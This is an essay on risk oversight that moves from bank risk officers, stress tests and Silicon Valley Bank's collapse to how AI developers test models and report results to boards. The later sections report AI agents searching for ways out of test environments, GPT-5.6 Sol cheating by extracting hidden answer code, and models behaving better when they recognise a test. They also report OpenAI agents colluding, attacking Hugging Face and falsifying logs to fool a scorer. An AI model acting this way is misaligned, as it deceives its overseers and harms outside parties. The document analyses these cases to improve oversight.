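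Aebi and colleagues also explain why good results in a crash might not persuade banks to give CROs more power. Before the crisis, banks were earning returns on equity of around 30%. A CRO who made a bank cut its risks in 2005 would have lowered its profits relative to its rivals' for two years, and shareholders might well have blamed the CRO.

### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank will probably both lend carefully and hire a powerful CRO. Banks with powerful CROs would then do better in a crisis even if the CROs changed nothing. Aebi and colleagues compared different banks at one date, and that comparison alone cannot rule this out.

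The bias can also run the other way, making strong risk departments look less effective than they are. A bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong risk department, so strong departments would appear at dangerous banks. Ellul and Yerramilli found some signs of this, because companies with less capital and more derivatives trading had a higher index.

One study used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test whether banks mainly hire strong risk officers in response to danger. If they do, the banks that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their risk management most afterwards. Instead, their risk management index remained lower than other banks' from 1999 to 2009 and rose no faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable and shapes both its lending and its choice of risk officer, which is a good reason to be suspicious of simple comparisons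 between banks.

The index still predicted lower tail risk when each company was compared with itself over time. This comparison controls for the parts of a company's culture that stay the same, but not for changes in culture. A new chief executive might sell the riskiest loans and promote the CRO in the same year, and the promotion would then appear to have reduced the risk when the sale did.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli needed an instrumental variable, meaning something that would push a company to strengthen its risk management without otherwise affecting its later risk. They used the average change in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other companies of similar size. This predicted a company's own index in later years, and the part of the index it predicted was associated with lower tail risk.

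The method fails if companies of similar size also changed their businesses in similar ways. That is quite possible, because Congress removed some restrictions on banks' activities in 1999, in the middle of the period. The authors claim only that changes in companies' appetite for risk cannot entirely explain their results, and they think both explanations are important in practice, which seems about right.

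### What happened when the law required them

The Dodd-Frank Act offers a better test, because it made some banks appoint risk committees and CROs they had not chosen to have. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan and three colleagues used data from 2005 to 2018 to test whether those banks became safer.

One of their methods was difference-in-differences. They took banks that were large enough for the law to cover but did not yet comply when it passed, and compared them with banks that already complied. Suppose that the typical daily swing in share prices fell from 3.0% to 2.0% at the banks that had to change, and from 2.8% to 1.8% at those that didn't. The estimated effect of the requirement would be

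(2.0 − 3.0) − (1.8 − 2.8) = 0.

Risk fell by the same amount in both groups, so the committee and the CRO don't explain the fall. A researcher who looked only at the first group would see risk fall by a third and might conclude that the law's requirement had worked. Something like this appears to have happened at real banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reported in a 2019 version of their paper that banks' risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the committees or CROs.

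Their other method was to compare banks just above and just below the $10 billion asset threshold for a risk committee, on the theory that these banks are much alike apart from the legal requirement. They used banks with assets of $3 billion to $17 billion. They couldn't do the same for CROs because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold.

The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk that included share-price swings, tail risk and bad loans. The requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant effect in the other 83%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. At the conventional 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a significant result in each direction about 2.5% of the time, so the 3% is no evidence of a benefit. The 14% looks more worrying, but the versions share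 much of the same data, and a few unusual banks could affect many of them at once.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that creating these posts makes banks safer, but it is weaker evidence about what a powerful CRO can do. A bank that doesn't want a CRO can obey the law by appointing one and ignoring them. Some banks may also have changed little except a job title, since all the companies in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO, or someone in an equivalent role, by 2008. Others had set up their committees long before the law. Fifth Third Bancorp, for example, had a risk and compliance committee under that name from 2003, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*.

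There was also no general banking crisis between the requirement taking effect and the end of the data in 2018. If a good CRO is most valuable when markets collapse, as Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest, data from calm years would not show much of the benefit. And a risk committee might do its job well without reducing risk, for example by checking that the bank can safely lend more.

### How a risk officer could increase risk

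Some sociologists think that CROs made banks more dangerous. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, when many of them appointed CROs and their holdings of new and untested derivatives soared. They argue that the CROs helped to cause this increase in two ways.

The first concerns what the CROs were trying to achieve. According to Pernell, risk experts won influence in banks by offering to increase profits rather than only telling colleagues to stop. They aimed to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", which meant taking as much profitable risk as the bank's limits allowed. The American Sociological Association quotes her as saying that CROs saw derivatives as tools for bringing risk "up to the edge of allowable limits".

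The other explanation is that once a bank has a senior executive in charge of risk, traders and lenders may assume that risk is being handled and become less careful themselves. Psychologists call a related effect moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to behave irresponsibly afterwards. The three lines model depends on the first line looking after its own risks, so this would damage the part of the system where problems can be seen earliest.

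Pernell and her colleagues measured banks' use of derivatives, not their risk of failure. A bank can use a derivative to protect itself against a fall in prices as well as to bet on a rise. Their finding is also compatible with that of Ellul and Yerramilli, who found no significant relationship between the strength of a company's risk management before the crisis and its derivatives trading during it. A CRO could plausibly encourage trading in new products and still reduce the losses on the worst days. But Pernell's study undermines the assumption that a risk officer will always be the most cautious executive. A board should therefore find out how its CRO understands the job before giving the CRO more power.

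### Independent directors and expert directors

Directors with expertise are harder to find when they must also be independent, and before the crisis boards often settled for independence alone. In about 69% of the yearly observations in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, no independent director on the committee responsible for risk had previously worked in the financial industry. Such a committee can hold an executive session with the CRO, but its members may struggle to understand what the CRO tells them.

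Financial experts on boards don't seem to have made banks more cautious. Aebi and colleagues summarise a 2010 draft by Minton, Taillard and Williamson, who found that American banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed better before the crisis, but performed worse during it. Expert directors may have been more confident that they understood the risks, or they may have been right that the risks were profitable but underestimated the possible losses.

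Expertise on the board may also displace expertise below it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with more directors from the financial industry scored lower on their index of risk management, which they interpret as a sign that companies treat board expertise and risk management as substitutes. A bank that recruits a retired banker to its board and then spends less on its risk department could easily end up worse off, because a part-time director can't do the department's daily work of adding up the loans.

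The evidence on independence is mixed. Aebi and colleagues describe two international studies, one of 98 banks and one of 296 financial companies, in which companies whose boards looked better by the usual governance standards had worse share returns during the crisis. In the larger study, companies with more independent boards did worse. A third study, of about 300 American banks, found the opposite.

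Part of the disagreement comes from measuring safety by share prices. In the study of 296 companies, those with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis. This reduced the value of existing shares but made the companies less likely to fail, which was good for creditors such as depositors.

A more serious problem is that most independent directors are independent of managers but not of shareholders. Shareholders keep the profits when a bank's risks succeed but share the losses with depositors, creditors and governments when they fail. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies can also tolerate the failure of one. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher tail risk at banks where large institutional investors owned more of the shares. An independent chair who serves those investors faithfully may encourage the CRO to accept more risk.

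The Federal Reserve's rule handles the trade-off by letting the independent chair and the member with risk experience be different directors. This is practical, but a chair who knows little about banking then has to rely on a colleague to recognise a bad answer. A retired risk manager from another bank could fill both roles, but there are few such people, and they learned what counts as a normal risk from the same industry as the managers they would supervise.

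## What does stress testing show a board that routine reports do not?

A stress test estimates what would happen to the company under severe conditions set in advance. Routine reports mostly describe what has already happened or what managers expect to happen next. Directors who learned a business in good years can mistake good conditions for normal ones, and routine reports rarely correct this.

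The bank with $10 billion of office loans first expected to lose $80 million on them. A stress test might assume a deep recession in which borrowers who owe 30% of the money default. Empty buildings then sell for very little, so the bank loses 60% of what they owe:

$10 billion × 0.30 × 0.60 = $1.8 billion.

Both estimates could be right. Directors can use the first to see what an ordinary year will cost, and the second to help judge whether the bank could survive a terrible one.

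### How a bank stress test works

The Federal Reserve began stress testing the largest American banks during the financial crisis. It writes a severe recession scenario with figures for variables such as unemployment, property prices and interest rates. Each bank supplies data about its loans and investments. The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to project each bank's losses, revenues and expenses from the scenario and the data, as its *Background* (2026) to the latest results explains.

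The projections show how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Federal Reserve divides it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. This ratio must not fall below 4.5%.

Suppose that a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 12%. In the scenario it loses $7 billion on its loans and investments but earns $3 billion from its ordinary business. Its remaining capital is

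$12 billion − $7 billion + $3 billion = $8 billion,

which gives a ratio of 8%, well above the minimum. If the losses were $11 billion, the bank would have $4 billion left. Its ratio would be 4%, and it would fail the test. (A real test follows the bank for nine quarters, allows for changes in its assets, and uses the lowest ratio along the way.)

A reverse stress test starts with the failure and works backwards. This bank reaches the minimum when it has $4.5 billion of capital left, so the loss that would take it there is

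$12 billion + $3 billion − $4.5 billion = $10.5 billion.

The directors can then ask what could cause a loss of $10.5 billion. If the CRO can describe three plausible ways this could happen, the bank has a problem, even if it has just passed the ordinary stress test. A reverse test is useful when nobody is confident which scenario to choose, although somebody still has to judge how likely a scenario that causes such a loss is.

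### Who chooses the bad year

If the head of lending chose the scenario, he would probably pick a mild recession in which office property did fairly well, and he might sincerely believe it was realistic. When a supervisor sets the scenario, he can't choose conditions that favor his own loans, and the directors don't need to know enough about property to argue with him.

Someone outside the bank can also apply the same conditions to its rivals. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* show that in the 2026 scenario, American Express's ratio fell by 0.8 percentage points, Bank of America's by 1.4 and Ally's by 2.5. Ally's directors could reasonably ask why their bank did worse than the other two. The answer might just be that Ally lends a lot to car buyers, but most directors couldn't think of as good a question from their own bank's reports alone.

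Comparisons between years are less reliable. The 32 banks in the 2026 test lost about $708 billion in the scenario, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%. American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* reports that this was the smallest fall since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* attributes the good result to higher interest rates in the scenario rather than to better loans. A board that sees its bank's result improve needs to know whether the scenario was easier than the year before.

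The supervisor also depends on the bank for data, so any omission in the lending department's files would carry over into the supervisor's models. Risk-takers no longer choose the scenario in a stress test, but they still provide many of the facts.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

Banks have complained for years that the Federal Reserve's stress tests are subjective and unpredictable. They care about the results because the Federal Reserve uses them to set a "stress capital buffer", extra capital that a bank must hold above the minimum. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the scenarios before the Federal Reserve uses them.

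The Federal Reserve had already promised reforms. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models in full for the first time. In February 2026 it kept the buffers at their existing levels until 2027, so that it could consider comments on the models before using them to set new requirements (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test therefore did not change any bank's buffer.

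The Federal Reserve adopted the final stress test rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and any important changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever hurts them more. Averaging will begin in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, with little effect on total capital, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

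Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that the old system was opaque and that publishing the models will help the public understand the tests. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*, also reports that she thinks examiners and banks should compare findings from their separate tests. Michael Barr, who held her job until early 2025, cast the dissenting vote on the final rules. He said they would significantly weaken the test and leave the country relying on one that lacked credibility.

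Critics worry most that banks will game the published model. Suppose it projects losses of 18% on office loans and 10% on loans to shopping centres, but the two are equally risky. A bank could replace $5 billion of office loans with the same amount of shopping-centre loans. Its projected losses would fall by $400 million, but it would be no safer. If every bank exploited the same flaw, they would all end up with too many shopping-centre loans.

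Secret models also have flaws, and outsiders can't point them out. Bank regulators tell banks to let independent experts criticise their models, so it is a little awkward for the Federal Reserve to keep its own models secret. Critics of publishing the models still seem right to worry, because a bank that knows the model can adjust its loans over several years to suit it. It would be safer to publish the models and also run some tests that banks have not seen.

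Averaging stress test results over two years makes it easier to plan how much capital to hold, but it can also hide deterioration from directors. If a bank's projected fall is 2 points one year and 4 points the next, the average is 3, and a risk committee that looked only at the average would miss half of the deterioration.

### Silicon Valley Bank's limits and assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) repeatedly failed its own stress tests in 2022 and collapsed the following March. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers, its directors and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors in a review that April. The review calls for the same caution as Wells Fargo's report on its own sales scandal, because the Federal Reserve was partly judging itself, but it contains a lot of evidence from inside the bank.

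SVB's customers were mostly technology companies and the investors who funded them. They deposited so much money during the technology boom that the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of this money into long-term bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, bonds and other securities made up 55% of its assets by the end of 2022, compared with 25% at similar banks, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Uninsured depositors stood to lose money if the bank failed, so they had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

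The bonds were very unlikely to default, but they would lose value if interest rates rose, because new bonds would pay more. SVB planned to hold most of them until they matured, and accounting rules let it value those bonds at what it had paid. Its capital ratio at the end of 2022 was therefore 12%, compared with 10% at similar banks. A director who relied on that figure would have thought SVB was safer than those banks.

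SVB had two main measures of how a change in interest rates would affect it. One estimated the effect on its income over the next year, and the other, economic value of equity (EVE), estimated the effect on the long-term value of what the bank owned minus what it owed. Higher rates looked good for SVB on the income measure but dangerous on the EVE measure. SVB had exceeded its EVE limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

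In April 2022 managers responded by assuming that customers would keep their deposits at the bank for longer, which reduced the measured risk. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds and $90 billion of deposits. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about 6% of their value, or $6 billion. Low-interest deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and more so the longer they stay. If the gain is 2% of the deposits, or $1.8 billion, the bank's net loss is $4.2 billion. If managers assume that the deposits will stay twice as long, the gain might double to $3.6 billion and the measured loss would shrink to $2.4 billion, even though the bank would still have the same bonds and deposits.

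The result of a reverse stress test would also have depended on the assumption used. The invented bank has $10 billion more in bonds than it owes. Under the first assumption, a rise in interest rates of about 2.4 percentage points would wipe out that surplus. Under the second, it would take a rise of about 4.2 points. Directors who saw only the second figure could think the bank was much safer than it was.

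SVB had little support for its new assumption, because many of the deposits were recent and rising rates usually encourage customers to move their money. The new assumption brought EVE back within its limits only temporarily. SVB had also started removing its hedges against rising rates in March, and it removed the last of these income protections in July. Managers were more worried that falling rates would reduce profits.

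### Silicon Valley Bank's months without a chief risk officer

SVB's chief executive said in February 2022 that he intended to replace the CRO, who left in April. SVB did not fill the post until December, although the Federal Reserve requires a bank of that size to have a CRO. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department. Supervisors considered citing SVB for breaking the rule but decided not to, because the bank was looking for a replacement.

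The CRO vacancy probably made things worse, but it does not explain the failure by itself. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the departing CRO lacked the experience for such a large bank. SVB had also exceeded its EVE limits for years while it had a CRO. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a financial risk group that worked with the business more than it challenged it, and internal auditors who found errors but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

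### What Silicon Valley Bank's board saw

The board's risk committee was told about the EVE breaches, but the review found no evidence that the full board was. The board's risk appetite statement left out EVE and covered only the income measure, which assumed that interest rates would fall gradually by one percentage point. The directors had in effect asked to be warned about falling rates, when the danger was that rates would rise.

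SVB's risk committee more than doubled its number of meetings, to 18, according to Legal Dive. In May 2022 supervisors told SVB that its board's oversight of risk was inadequate. Yet the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that executives' bonuses still depended on profits and share returns, and that the directors who set them relied entirely on the chief executive's recommendations for other senior executives. The directors decided against cutting pay over the weaknesses in risk management because they feared that executives would leave.

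SVB also tested whether it had enough cash, or assets it could quickly turn into cash, to survive a wave of withdrawals. In November 2021 supervisors criticised these tests as too mild. SVB made them harder, began to fail them in July 2022, and by the end of August was about $18 billion short of what it would need in a 30-day crisis. Managers called this an "operational" shortfall. In October they changed two assumptions, which together cut the bank's projected needs by about $13 billion. The review could not establish why they made the changes, but called them an inappropriate way to get back within a limit.

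Managers did not properly draw the directors' attention to the cash problem until November 2022. In January and February 2023 they told the board that some measures were still over their limits, but the board papers showed no growing urgency about the drastic steps the bank would take in March. According to Bloomberg Law, SVB's last annual report, published that February, left out the EVE figure without explanation after the bank had disclosed it to investors for about a decade.

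On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Even SVB's tougher stress tests had assumed that many withdrawals would come only after the first 30 days.

The Federal Reserve's own stress test, though independent of the bank, might not have helped. SVB was not due to take it until 2024 under the rules for banks that had recently grown large. The 2022 scenario also assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out, and falling rates would have made SVB's bonds more valuable. Almost every scenario had assumed falling short-term rates, with exceptions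 in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023).

SVB's internal tests detected some of the danger, and the EVE measure detected it years in advance. But managers could change the assumptions when they disliked the results, and the directors who knew about the breaches did not make managers reduce the risk.

### Stress tests for AI models

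At an AI developer, the closest equivalents to stress tests are technical evaluations that create bad conditions on purpose, for example by switching off the safeguards. A routine report might show the board that the safeguards block 99% of malicious requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them, or for someone who stole the model and removed them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that outside testers switch off a developer's filters against cyberattacks and give its newest model tasks in a simulated network. In 30% of runs, the model attacks a simulated computer that nobody asked it to touch, compared with 6% for the previous model.

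These figures would give the directors a good reason to ask how much the company relies on the filters. The filters would normally be on, so the figures would not mean that the new model attacks someone in 30% of ordinary uses. But a filter that looks for malicious requests may be little help when the user's request is innocent, while one that monitors the model's actions might stop the attack. The comparison with the previous model is also useful, because the newer model's rate is five times as high. A report that covered only how well the new model performed its assigned tasks could miss this.

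Testers can also try hard to draw out everything a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They give it better tools, expert instructions, more time or extra training on similar tasks. Even repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is

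1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A board that saw only the 5% result might think the model was nearly harmless. But a criminal group could keep trying for months, so a test that allows one attempt with basic tools is like a stress test that assumes a mild recession. The board should ask how hard the testers tried as well as how the model scored.

Incident exercises test the company rather than the model. Suppose staff discover on a Saturday that one of the developer's AI agents seems to have entered another company's network. An exercise would show who has the authority to shut the agent down, whether that person answers the phone, and how long the news takes to reach the chair of the risk committee. A written plan can't show this very well. SVB had a plan for raising emergency cash, but in 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve. When the run came, it struggled to move its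 bonds to where it could borrow against them.

A reverse stress test would start with a failure, such as the directors first hearing about a serious incident from a journalist, and work backward to what would have to go wrong to cause it. If one manager's absence would be enough, the directors would learn that incident reporting depends too heavily on that person.

### No agreed scenario, unit or minimum

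AI developers have no agreed scenario for stress testing their models. One developer might test a model with its safeguards on and allow it one attempt at each task, while another switches them off and allows 20. A director could learn very little from their results about which model was more dangerous. A government institute can help by putting models from different developers through the same tests. It would still have to decide how skilled and patient the imaginary attacker is, and unlike the Federal Reserve, it has no long record of past disasters on which to base a scenario.

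An AI developer's test results also lack a common unit. The developer can't add a 30% rate of unrequested attacks to a 64% chance of completing a dangerous task, or subtract a filter's success rate from either. A bank can add its losses on offices to its losses on bonds and compare the total with its capital, because all three are in dollars. The developer could try to estimate the expected harm in lives or money, but it would have to guess how many attackers there are and what they would do.

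AI stress tests also have no agreed pass mark. A bank with a capital ratio of 4% fails regardless of its chief executive's opinion, but nobody has established what rate of unrequested attacks by an AI model is acceptable, so a director could not say whether even 6% was a pass. Capability thresholds are the nearest equivalent, but developers set their own and can change them after seeing the results.

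A risk committee could do some of this for its own company. It could approve the conditions and the pass mark before a test and keep them the same for the next model. It could also require managers who change an assumption to report the result under both the old and new assumptions. Under that rule, SVB's directors would have seen both EVE figures in April 2022.

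## What is lost between a technical evaluation and the board?

Even if a risk committee sets the conditions and the pass mark for a test, its members will normally learn the result from a summary. Several groups handle a result before it reaches the directors, and each shortens it. Warnings can also fail to reach them. Staff at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents were getting out of their test environments, but the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents had attacked another company.

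### One result on its way up

Suppose a developer tests 20 times whether its new AI agent will break out of a closed network when it cannot finish a task there. The agent never gets out, but in three runs it spends hours looking for a way out and is still looking when it reaches the time limit.

An evaluation's run logs record every command the agent gave and the reasoning it wrote down. They can come to hundreds of pages per run, so a program scores the runs and researchers read a sample. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people who knew OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Anything the program doesn't score and the researchers don't read is lost at this stage.

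The evaluation team then decides what counts as a failure. In this example it counts escapes, so it reports 0 failures in 20 and mentions the three long searches in an appendix. If it had counted attempts, the result would have been 3 in 20. Two or three researchers may settle this in an afternoon, and people higher up may never learn that there was a choice.

The safety report states that the agent did not leave its test environment and is below the developer's capability threshold. It leaves out the appendix and the number of runs. Published reports contain verdicts like this too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is detailed, but its opening summary says only that none of the three models reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A reader who stops there can't tell how far below the threshold each model was.

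At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of safety leaders from several departments, judges how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Suppose the invented developer has a similar group of seven, and two members want 300 more runs, which would take a fortnight. The other five think extra monitoring would be enough, and the two give way. The group recommends releasing the agent with extra monitoring and does not mention that anyone wanted to wait.

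The chief executive reads the recommendation alongside a launch date and news about competitors, then decides whether to release the agent and what to tell the board. By then the chief executive may not know that the agent looked for a way out, and so would not be hiding it from the board. The chief executive may also leave the subject to others. OpenAI employees told *The New York Times* that the company's president and chief information security officer made many of the daily security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

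The board paper has one line on the subject: "Autonomy: green. No threshold crossed." The chief executive's staff write it. The chair of the risk committee could send it back, but nothing in it looks wrong.

A director would get a much more useful answer by asking whether the agent had ever tried to break out than by asking whether it had crossed a threshold. But a director who has read only the board paper has little reason to think of asking about break-out attempts.

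### What 20 clean runs can rule out

If the director did learn that there were no failures in 20 runs, it would sound reassuring. But suppose that the agent really breaks out in a share *p* of runs. If the runs are independent of each other, the chance of 20 clean ones is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At the usual 95% confidence level, statisticians rule out only those values of *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the solution to

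(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05,

which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

So an agent that breaks out about one time in seven could still produce this result. With 300 clean runs, the same calculation gives about 1%. At that rate, the agent would still break out about 100 times if customers used it 10,000 times.

A shortcut for this calculation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs. The team would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate higher than one in 10,000.

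These figures are upper limits, and the true rate might be zero. But a small test can't reliably distinguish a safe agent from a moderately dangerous one. An agent that breaks out 1% of the time would get through 20 runs without a failure about 82% of the time. "No failures" could describe 20 runs or 30,000, so the number of runs is probably the most useful thing to add to the board paper.

### Three time horizons for one model

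The choice of what to count can matter more than the number of runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is not how long the model can keep running.

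GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly when METR (2026) evaluated it. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, and a director who saw only one result might have drawn a very different conclusion depending on which one it was.

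| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a director might conclude from the figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model can do about a day and a half of work. Rivals have similar models, so existing safeguards will do. |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model can do nearly two weeks of work. It is well ahead of its rivals and needs stronger safeguards. |
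| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model can do nearly seven weeks of work. The company should consider delaying its release. |

The lowest figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The middle figure is the least certain, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. The top of the middle figure's confidence interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

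METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusions may well be right, but a director told only that an outside evaluator had found the model below the threshold would not know how much that finding relied on the company's own data.

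METR also needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. For this reason, METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The cheating was arguably more important for a risk committee than any of the three figures. METR's standard method counts an attempt to cheat as a failure, so a model that breaks the rules to get an answer receives the same mark as one that gives up. A board that saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not learn about the cheating that made the model hard to measure.

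### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it.

Suppose that an agent breaks the rules in 5% of ordinary uses. It recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The testers will then see a failure rate of only

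0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

Even if the board paid for 30,000 runs, the estimate would be very precise but still ten times too low.

METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. METR was still somewhat reassured, because the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A board, however, would normally welcome such a drop. METR adds that ordinary tests before release cannot settle whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, because the testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

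Some models have already tried to deceive the programs that score them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents looked for ways to falsify their logs because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the logs examined, though only on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated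 scorer rather than people.

OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day in August, says that none of the observed attempts affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless the two refer to different records. The apparent conflict matters because everyone further up, including the board, relies on the logs being accurate.

The two reports also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. That motive would be more worrying, because agents that learn how to fool scorers could cheat on other evaluations as well.

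Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it gives customers, and found that the agents' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those protections, so the finding does not apply to them.

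### Tests that draw out too little

Even a model that hides nothing can look weaker than it is if testers don't draw out its full ability. OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents different limits on how much reasoning they could write. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to probe their environment and eventually join the unauthorised message board. A cheaper test with a low limit might have found less ability and less misbehaviour, which would have made the results look better.

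Task difficulty mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An average over all 898 tasks would therefore hide the conditions in which the agents were most likely to break the rules. These conditions can also arise outside the test, because customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

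Most tests also measure one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the message board achieved things that similar agents would probably not have managed alone, because they shared tools and divided up the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

This kind of cooperation also makes the calculation for clean runs less reliable, because the calculation assumes that one run does not affect another. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their task. A board could learn little from a hundred clean runs by isolated agents about what the same agents might do once they could talk to each other.

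The evaluation team usually decides how much effort to put into getting the best performance from a model, within the limits of its budget and the release date. A director can check this decision without technical knowledge by asking for the model's score at several levels of effort. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the team has not yet found the most the model can do.

### Results just below a threshold

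Thresholds give staff a reason to want a particular result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the framework calls for stopping development of a model that reaches "Critical" capability in certain areas. A small difference in a score could therefore set a developer's work back by months.

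Nobody has to falsify anything for this to affect the result. Suppose that a developer's threshold is half the tasks in a test and its new model solves 52 out of 100. Disappointed researchers go back over the 52 tasks and discover that six had a flaw that made them too easy. They remove the six, which is reasonable, and the score becomes

46 ÷ 94 = 49%.

The model is now below the threshold. But nobody has gone back over the 48 tasks that it failed. If four of those were also faulty, because the scorer rejected correct answers, the researchers should remove them as well. The score would then be

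46 ÷ 90 = 51%,

and the model would be over the threshold again. The researchers made no false statement, but they checked only the results they disliked. Silicon Valley Bank's managers were similarly selective when they reconsidered their assumptions about deposits after the bank had broken its limits.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens at AI developers, because they rarely see the scores before and after such corrections. The pressure clearly doesn't always prevent a high risk rating. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" risks for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, and later classified its next main model, Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

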